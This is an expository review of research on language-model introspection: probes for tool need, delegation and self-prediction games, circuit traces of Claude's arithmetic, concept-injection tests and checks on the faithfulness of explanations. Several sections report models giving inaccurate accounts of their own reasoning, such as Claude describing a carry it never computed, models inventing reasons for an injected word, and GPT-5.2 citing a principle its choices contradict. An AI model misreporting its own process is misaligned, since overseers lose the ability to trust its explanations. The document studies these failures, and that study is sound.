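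The difficulty levels in When2Tool don't fully explain the probe's accuracy. Guessing that Qwen3-4B needs tools on every hard task and no others would be right about 72% of the time, based on the model's unaided accuracy across the 18 environments. The probe was right on 87.7% of the single-step tasks. When Sun and colleagues examined each difficulty level separately, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96.

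But tasks at the same level still differ in ways that a reader can see. One easy task is to name the capital of France, and another is to give the MD5 hash of "hello", a scrambled string that is laborious to compute by hand. A probe could rank these correctly by recognising the type of task. Sun and colleagues held out two of the five environments in each category while training the probe, and they report similar results. But their test also included the three environments used in training, so it is a limited check.

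Sun and colleagues also trained a probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using data on which tasks Qwen3-4B had got right. At nearly the same number of calls, prefilling with this probe gave an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's failures. The 2.6-point difference may reflect something specific to the model, or it may come from the latter probe's larger training set, which included medium tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that the probe is independent of surface cues.

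The weaker results on factual questions support the same conclusion. A longer arithmetic expression with bigger numbers is usually harder, but an obscure factual question can be as short and simple as a famous one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity* gives this as the likely reason its probes did worse on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues trained probes on six existing sets of factual questions and got AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84, well below most of the scores on their own benchmark.

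Two more controls would make the test stricter. Researchers could train a classifier on the question's text alone, using the same record of the model's successes and failures, and they could train a probe on a second model's hidden states to predict the first model's failures. Suppose two models have the same needs on 80 out of 100 questions and opposite needs on the other 20. A predictor that uses only difficulty must give the same answer for both models, but it can still be right 90% of the time, averaged across the two. Only the 20 questions where the models differ could reveal self-knowledge. If the second model's hidden states predict the first model's failures on those questions too, the probe offers no evidence of privileged access. Neither Sun and colleagues nor *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity* reports either control.

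Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compare probes with text-only classifiers in *Structured but Silent*. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. These labels describe the request, not the model's ability. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of requests. Classifiers given only the words, or a separate encoder's summary of them, did so for 83–86%. Someone without access to the models' internals could therefore achieve most of the probes' success with fairly crude methods.

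The gap widened when the wording was misleading. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On 220 such requests, the probes scored 58–62% and the text-only classifiers 36–39%. The hidden states clearly contain more than keywords, as expected from a network that understands sentences. But another capable reader could also understand the request, and the four models' probes had very similar scores.

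Choo and colleagues named their paper for a different gap, between the labels that probes recovered and those the models gave in words. Given definitions and four examples, the models stated all three labels correctly for only 54–69% of requests. The probes had learned from 1,600 labelled examples, so they had much more opportunity to pick up the researchers' conventions. Llama 3.1 8B's stated labels fell short of the probes' by only 1.2 points on whether a request changes the world, where the prompt gave an explicit rule about verbs, but by 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information, which is vaguer. Much of the gap may therefore come from the models' unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme.

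*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a monitoring study, has a similar limitation. It labels a step as needing a tool if the dataset's reference solution used one there, whether or not the model could have managed without it. Probes on the models' hidden states predicted the next step's label correctly 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 81.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy was lower, at 75.3% and 71.4%, for probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features out of many thousands.

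The most predictive features were mainly about visible content, such as numbers, mathematical expressions and formal language. When Tatsat and Shater replayed held-out tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps where the reference solution used one. The sparse-feature probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions, which suggests a gap between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it. But on the test data as a whole, the probe also signalled a need at about 23% of the steps where the reference used no tool, whereas the model made unnecessary calls at only 7.7% of such steps in the replay. The probe may therefore have caught some of the omissions because it signals a need more readily than the model calls a tool.

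### Handing the question to someone else

Probing requires access to hidden states, so these studies used open models. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game that needs only the model's answers, so it can also test commercial models. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each of a series of difficult questions or pass it to a teammate. The goal is to maximise the team's number of correct answers. Before the game, the model is shown how often the teammate was right on similar questions.

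A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should do better than one that can't, because it can delegate only those questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50, while its teammate has a 70% chance on every question. On average, the model would get 60 correct answers by answering everything itself and 70 by delegating everything. Delegating only the second 50 would give 80, with 45 from the model and 35 from its teammate.

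The researchers first had each model answer every question, then compared its accuracy with the team's. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, eight of the 11 models improved on their own score by more than chance. On SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers, only two did. To find out whether the content of the questions or their format caused the difference, the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded on the multiple-choice version, and far fewer models succeeded on GPQA when it required short answers.

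A poor team score can come from bad strategy as well as poor self-knowledge. On the short factual questions, Grok-3 delegated too much, while GPT-4o was overconfident and delegated too little. The researchers therefore also calculated the MCC between a model's choice to answer and whether it had originally answered that question correctly. Most models scored significantly above zero on all the datasets, so the formats differ less on this measure, but the highest score was only 0.32.

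Even 0.32 may overstate a model's self-knowledge, because a model can delegate long or technical-looking questions without consulting anything about itself. The researchers adjusted statistically for several surface cues, including question length, and five models, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, still showed a significant link on all four datasets. This controls for visible difficulty better than the tool studies did, but it covers only the cues that the researchers thought to measure. They found that the models also relied on signs of difficulty that didn't predict the models' own mistakes.

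Their follow-up tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice question that it answered in a separate session. The prompt says that its earlier answer was wrong and tells it to choose a different one, without revealing the earlier answer. To obey, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Some answers change simply because the prompt is different, so the researchers ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". They scored each model by

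(changes in the game − changes in the neutral version) / (100% − changes in the neutral version)

For example, a model that changed 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version would score 40/80, or 50%. Several models scored above zero on both datasets, and newer and larger ones generally did better.

A model could also raise its score without predicting anything. Most models chose the correct option more often than chance on questions they had first got wrong, so random guessing doesn't seem to be the explanation. They also didn't deliberately pick implausible options. Among the four models whose probabilities are available, between 44% and 73% of changed answers went to the option that had been second most likely in the original session. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, the probabilities were more spread out in the game than before, so these models may have changed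 more answers just because they favored any one option less strongly.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became more committed, so their results are harder to dismiss. They might have silently worked out the question again and rejected the first answer that came up. They might also have avoided the most tempting option, which is a good guess at anyone's wrong answer. Researchers could test this by telling Grok-3 that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and having it choose a different answer. If Grok-3 avoided GPT-4o's answer as reliably as GPT-4o did, a model could succeed in the game without any special knowledge of itself.

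## Self-reports checked against the model's internal workings

If a model answers "95" to 36 + 59 and gives no working, only evidence about its internal computation can show whether its explanation of how it got the answer is true.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers broke down the internal states of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, each of which responds to some recognisable property of the input, and traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. To find out what an arithmetic feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign.

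The trace for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Neither path contains the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model to explain briefly how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced the 95 in that conversation too and found the same set of features as in the bare sum. So putting the sum in a chat hadn't made the model switch to column addition.

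About half of the reply is right. The network did combine 6 and 9, using what amounts to a memorised addition table for single digits. But nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1. The rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary, because it already puts the answer in the nineties.

This is one exchange about one sum, and such traces capture only part of a computation. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger because the researchers also changed that path. They found the same 6 + 9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The citation doesn't mention a sum, so an explanation based on the text alone would have little reason to mention addition.

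Accounts of addition in other models differ. Researchers have described GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and other models as using many heuristics, in which single neurons respond to patterns such as a result within a certain range and together make the right answer more likely. Another account is that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. Some small networks trained only on addition handle each digit position separately and do compute something like a carry.

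These accounts may overlap. Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so a rotation with a period of ten and a feature for "ends in 5" could be two descriptions of the same state. But the digit-by-digit networks show that "I carried the 1" could be true of one network and false of another that gives the same answer.

### True of the page, false of the network

Claude's explanation would have been correct if it had written out the sum. Column addition is an obvious way to show the working, and in Dalton's experiments the written carries affected the answer. Claude could have named and carried out this method in text, but it attributed the method to an answer it had produced without writing any steps.

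This mistake is unsurprising given how models learn. People usually describe carrying when they explain how they added two numbers, and a model trained to predict their writing learns to do the same. It learns to produce correct answers through separate changes to its weights, and nothing in ordinary training makes its explanation depend on how the network does the sum.

The architecture doesn't rule out a better report, but the network would need additional weights to turn "the sum is near 92" into a sentence about estimating.

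A false explanation of this kind can also be hard to catch from Claude's answers alone. Anyone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer of 95, and its answer to every other sum it gets right. Mistakes would be more informative, because forgetting the carry gives 85 and never 105, whereas a poor estimate could give either.

### Asking whether a word was intended

Lindsey tested models' reports about their intentions by prefilling their answers. The prompt gives a Claude model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and asks what word it thinks about when it reads the sentence. The experimenter prefills a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that they didn't mean to say it.

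A model could do this just by detecting that bread is unrelated to clocks, so Lindsey changed the hidden states and left the text alone. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey took the hidden state just before the model's response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this direction to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled word.

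With the matching direction added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind. For "bread", it began to justify its answer and then backed away from the justification. Adding the direction only at the follow-up question had no similar effect, so the change had to come before the prefilled word.

Lindsey ran this experiment on several Claude models, using 50 pairs of sentences and words for each. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 changed their answers the most, and many of the others also changed theirs, but less. The comparison uses only the layer and strength that produced each model's largest change. The baseline includes runs with an unrelated word's direction, which controls for the mere presence of a disturbance.

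A model could judge a prefilled word by working out from the text how likely the word was, or by consulting the prediction it made before the word appeared. Lindsey favours the second explanation for Opus 4 and 4.1, because the text was identical with and without the added direction.

However, a modified version of the first explanation is still possible. The model has to use its hidden states for the sentence to judge how well "bread" fits, and Lindsey changed those states. If they now partly represent bread, the word will seem to fit, and the model may accept it without consulting any earlier prediction. The models could still copy the sentence out correctly, so the change hadn't erased the text, but a model can have access to the exact words of a sentence and still get its subject wrong.

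The question put to the model is also somewhat unclear. Suppose that, without a prefill, the model would have answered "time" with probability 0.5 and "clock" with probability 0.3. If the experimenter prefills "clock", the model could truthfully report at most that "clock" was fairly likely, because it hadn't selected any word before the prefill.

Lindsey used single words, but the same design could test choices of method. An experimenter could prefill "I will use the calculator" on a problem that the model nearly always works out by hand, then ask whether it had meant to use the calculator. The experimenter could repeat the test after adding to the model's activations a direction like the one Gong and colleagues used to produce tool calls. If the model's answer changed, its report would depend on the internal state that leads to the call and not only on the prefilled sentence.

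### Noticing a planted concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its neural activity and asked whether it detected one. The text didn't reveal the answer. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, production models never claimed to detect one.

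Lindsey tested whether the injections made the model more inclined to say "yes" to any question by asking it unrelated ones, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injecting the same directions did not make it say "yes" more often.

Even so, the model failed in most trials, and some failures show that an added direction can affect the model's words without producing a correct report. With the direction for "ocean" added, the model wrote that it didn't detect an injected thought, then continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

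Lindsey suggests that the successes may come from a narrow mechanism that detects activity unusual for the context. That would limit what the result implies about choices of method. Leaning towards the calculator for a long multiplication is normal, so such a mechanism would not detect it.

### Reporting learned preferences

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work, so researchers can check only a few self-reports that way. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by training models to follow decision rules the researchers already knew.

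They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. His two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character, Plunkett and colleagues drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character took the option *o* with the higher score:

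score(*o*) = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + ω₃*o*₃ + ω₄*o*₄ + ω₅*o*₅

Here ω₁ is the weight on the first attribute and *o*₁ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that the attributes are comparable. The training data contained 50 choices for each character but none of the weights. The weights were not predictable from common sense, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

After training, the researchers gave the models new choices and used the results to estimate the weights the models were actually using. These closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers told them to imagine making the same kinds of decision and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute.

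| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports may be a little more accurate than that, since an estimate of five weights from 50 choices contains some error. For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the models had without being taught them, so it did more than help them recall the installed weights.

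It is less clear what the model learned from the training on choices. After many examples in which Macbeth picks the condo with lower ceilings, it may have learned something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". It could use that fact both to choose a condo for him and to describe his tastes. The report would be correct, but the model would be recalling a fact about a character, not examining a decision. The training could also have changed the choices and the self-descriptions separately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain earlier results from models trained to take risks, and they say they are agnostic about whether their own models introspected.

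The results don't show privileged access, because an outsider who sees the models' choices can estimate the weights in use very well. The researchers estimated those weights this way themselves, from the models' behaviour. Someone with a fresh set of choices would probably come closer to the researchers' figures than the models' reports did.

The weights also describe only what the models choose, not how. The formula predicts their decisions, but the network may not reach them by multiplying five values by five weights and adding the results. Similarly, Claude doesn't carry the 1 in a sum, even though column addition predicts its answer perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues call the weights part of the models' "internal processes", but the experiment can't show that they are.

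### Training a model to explain its own features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same training in explaining the internal workings of one of them, then tested whether that model did best. The design follows studies in which fine-tuned models predict their own outputs.

Li and colleagues trained explainer models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder had already split Llama's hidden states into these features, and each had a description based on the text that activates it. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". Li and colleagues inserted a feature's direction into an explainer as if it were a word in the prompt, asked what kind of input activates it, and trained the explainer to give the description. Explainers whose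 hidden states differed in size from Llama's also needed a projection matrix to translate the direction.

The researchers then tested the explainers on 1,550 new features. A language model scored how well each description matched the feature's existing one. They also tested the explainers on whole hidden states and differences between two hidden states, which the explainers hadn't been trained on. These have no existing descriptions, so another model used the explainer's description to predict where each direction would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All scores are out of 100.

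| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random starting projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
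| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The model explained itself much better than Qwen3 8B or the far larger Llama 3.1 70B explained it, especially on the unfamiliar kinds of state, so general ability can't account for its success. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, explained it equally well. Li and colleagues found that an explainer's performance depended on how similar it was to the model it was explaining. A model is most similar to itself, but a closely related model can be similar enough to explain it just as well.

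Some of the larger model's disadvantage also came from having to translate the smaller model's hidden states. When the researchers trained its projection in advance to align the two models' hidden states, its score on whole hidden states rose from 12.6 to 33.8. A better projection might close more of the gap. If so, the smaller model's advantage would mainly be that it needs no translation, which is a real form of access but a less mysterious one than "introspection" suggests.

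The last row of the table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results without training, using the best of five attempts. On features, it scored well below the method of copying the description of the most similar training feature. With training, it needed only 0.8% of the examples to match that method. So the network seems to have had much of the relevant structure already, but it needed some training to describe it.

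Li and colleagues report the same pattern for two other kinds of question. The first is how the model's output would change if researchers replaced one of its hidden states with one from another prompt. The second is how its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint that the answer is B, were missing.

The question about missing input is the most relevant to choices of method. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, changing "write" to "discuss" was enough to stop a tool call. A model trained to answer such questions might be able to report that the verb made the difference. But it could give the same answer by predicting its behaviour on the altered prompt, without any information about how the verb affected the call.

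Even in the experiment on features, the researchers chose an internal direction and gave it to the model as an input. A model explaining how it has just added two numbers would have to find the relevant states for itself. Training also changes the explainer slightly but not the model it explains. Li and colleagues accept that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

### Which internal contents a model can report

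*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) proposes a general distinction between internal contents a model can put into words and those it can't. Its experiments mostly use Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers developed the Jacobian lens to find the reportable contents, and Dalton also used this lens on column addition.

For each layer, the lens uses a matrix *J*. It records how a small change in the hidden state at that layer affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens then converts a hidden state *h* into scores for words:

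lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

This is the usual formula for next-token probabilities, with *J* in place of all the remaining layers and a rescaling step called norm. A word ranks highly if states like *h* generally make the model more likely to write it, immediately or later. Each word therefore has its own direction in the hidden state. The researchers define a state's "J-space" component as the part that a small number of these directions can express. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

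In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" ranked highly in the lens. When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. In a more informative version of the test, they obtained a direction for each concept without the lens, using Lindsey's method of recording the model's state before it responds to "Tell me about" the concept. They then split each direction into its J-space component, which made up only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder, and scaled both parts to the same size. Exchanging the J-space component put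 the new word among the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, it no longer influenced the answer. Most of a concept's representation therefore influenced the answer only through a small, reportable part. This helps explain how a probe can find information that the model doesn't mention, since a probe can use the whole hidden state while a report seems to depend on only a fraction of it.

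The paper also identifies part of the route by which an internal state reaches the model's report. The researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at carrying J-space contents between positions. In a version of Lindsey's test for injected thoughts, the rate at which the model reported the injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. On ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

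### Computation that doesn't use the reportable contents

The researchers next looked for tasks that depend on information but don't use its reportable form. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

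A similar experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a text, the model has to track the line length so that it can break lines at the right point. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

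| Task | Does the relevant word appear in the lens? | Does the output follow the exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Rarely or never |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Rarely or never |
| State the length of the lines | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that length as a word | Yes | Yes |
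| Break new lines at the right length | No | No |

The tests are small, with eight passages for language and eleven for line length. But they show that a model can use information in one form and report it in another, and that asking a question can bring information into the reportable part that wasn't there while the model did the task. A correct answer to "how long are the lines?" is therefore weak evidence that the model was using a reportable count when it broke the lines.

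Addition may work the same way. If Claude combines a rough size with a last digit as automatically as it breaks lines, those steps may never reach the reportable part of the hidden state, and the model would have to get its explanation from somewhere else. The paper does not directly test the two paths for 36 + 59.

When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed the result of each operation in successively deeper layers, first 21, then 42, then 49. A model could perhaps report accurately that it had reached 21 before 42 but still be unable to describe accurately how it added 4 and 17.

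One experiment comes close to testing a choice of method. The prompt showed the model a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A. It said that the latest result had made the model either happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one ranked highly in the lens before the answer. Swapping the two strategies' directions flipped the model's choice.

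The network had therefore represented its choice of strategy in a form it could probably have put into words, and the choice controlled what it did next. Nobody asked the model to name the strategy, so this isn't a self-report. The case is also easy because the instructions named the two strategies and told the model to decide between them. A model that goes straight to a calculator without considering an alternative may handle that choice more as it handles a line break.

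The lens may miss some choices of method. It has one direction for each token, so it can show "calculator" if that is a single token, but it can show "column multiplication" only in pieces. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. If "calculator" and "column" both rank highly, the list doesn't show which method the model is about to use and which it has rejected.

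## Self-prediction studies

Researchers can test self-prediction from a model's outputs alone. They describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do, then put it in that situation in a separate conversation and compare its response with its prediction.

### How the test works

Suppose model A sometimes uses a calculator and sometimes answers without one. Researchers record its choices on a large set of problems and train A to predict them. They give a second model, B, the same training, then ask both models what A will do on new problems.

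| New problem | What A does | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided |
| 12 × 12 | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided |
| 15% of 80 | Calculator | Calculator | Calculator |
| 47 × 86 | Calculator | Calculator | Unaided |
| 3,817 × 2,946 | Calculator | Calculator | Calculator |
| 999 × 999 | Unaided | Calculator | Calculator |
| Correct forecasts | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

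Someone who said "calculator" every time would be right three times, so both models have learned something. B's score shows how far an outsider can get with A's record and the text of the problem. A had the same evidence and still did better, and the test counts that advantage as privileged access. (With six problems it could easily be luck, so real studies use far more.)

A might also be better at forecasting in general. To check this, researchers swap the roles and have both models predict B. If each model is better at predicting itself, general ability can't explain both results.

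### Forecasts of short answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the standard version of this test in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for one property of the response it would write, such as the second letter. In other questions, they asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

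Before any special training, the models did little better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on about 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5% after the same kind of training.

Each model was much worse at predicting the other. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate test with up to 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

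The trained models' forecasts also came to reflect the probabilities of alternative answers, even though the training examples contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated forecast of the second letter would give "a" a 70% chance. In one test of second letters, the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour was 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama. A model that can't know which method the sampler will pick could therefore still report how likely each one is.

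In another experiment, Binder and colleagues taught GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any prediction questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the mechanism. The forecasting question contains the whole original prompt, so the network can continue that prompt to "Fuji" and report the second letter, "u". They didn't examine the network's internals to test this, but it would explain why the forecasts followed the change in behaviour and why B had difficulty. Llama's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" depends on many details of its training, which other examples of its behaviour can't fully convey. Llama's advantage seems real, but it may come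 only from being the network that produces the answer.

### Where the advantage disappears

Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the property they had to predict depended on a long response. They failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues think that predicting these properties requires the network to simulate too many tokens in one forward pass.

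Most models also failed to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, which is similar to knowing whether they need a tool. Binder and colleagues report that an earlier study of this kind of prediction, using models at the level of GPT-3, found mixed but mostly positive evidence of a self-prediction advantage.

Sometimes a model can predict its own behaviour well, but no better than another model can. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained on the same record, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

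The training didn't produce general self-knowledge either. Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its score on a task about predicting tokens rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its overall score was 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a version of GPT-4o trained on similar tasks that didn't require self-prediction.

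### Competition from a near-twin

GPT-4o may predict Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama does because the two models differ in their training data and much else, not because Llama can introspect. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and designed a test that accounts for how similar the models are.

They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities that it gives the two sentences:

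direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A model's stated preference comes from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The researchers measured the stated and direct preferences of 21 open models, then calculated how well each model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of every model, including its own. Some of the models differed only in the random seed used in training.

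The match was generally closer for more similar models, but pairing a model with itself brought no further improvement. The result was the same when the models were asked which of two words better continued a text. Both ways of measuring grammatical knowledge were accurate, but they agreed only weakly with each other (Cohen's kappa of about 0.25).

This is a fair objection to Binder and colleagues' choice of comparison model. It also fits the finding that Llama 3 8B could explain Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B could. But equal performance by a nearly identical model doesn't rule out self-simulation, because that model can run almost the same simulation. An exact copy would always perform as well as the original, however good the original's access to itself.

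The questions were also about English, not the model. A model that has learned the grammatical rule doesn't need the probabilities it would give the two sentences to answer correctly, and those probabilities may even favor the wrong sentence. The result is better evidence that models don't use those probabilities to judge grammar than that they couldn't report them if asked.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues had two GPT and two Gemini models write a sentence and judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said the temperature was high, and when asked for a "factual" one, they said it was low. The actual setting made little difference. The models' judgments were no more accurate than chance, or than those of another model that saw the same prompt and sentence.

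Temperature is especially hard for a model to report because the network never receives the setting and can learn about it only from the sampled tokens. A model could in principle infer a high temperature from seeing many tokens it had considered unlikely, but this is indirect. Failure to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report a leaning towards the calculator, which the network itself computes.

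### Forecasts of what would change an answer

An explanation of a choice usually implies something about other cases. If a model says it used a calculator because the numbers were large, it should use one less often when they are small. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to make predictions like this.

An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts, edited each prompt and measured how the behaviour changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that calculates a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". In the forecasting task, a model received its own response and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted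 as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if it changed the rate by at most 15.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. Both models improved, but neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well or slightly better from the transcript alone, so any capable reader might have been able to infer most of what the models learned.

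The result conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found a self-prediction advantage in the same two models when they asked whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before it can learn to use any inside information. That pattern is simple when every question is about a hint, but their own questions ranged from coding errors to the plots of stories.

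*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached a more favourable conclusion by having other models make the forecasts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, both with and without its explanation. The benefit of the explanation is the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

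gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access.

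A simpler explanation is that the text reveals the model's opinions about which factors matter. A model that treats age as important in heart disease will tend to mention age when it explains one diagnosis and rely on age in the next. Another model's explanation reveals that other model's opinions, so the first model's explanation can be more useful for predicting its diagnoses even if the model didn't inspect its decision.

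The explanations could also be badly wrong. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

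### Forecasts of habits

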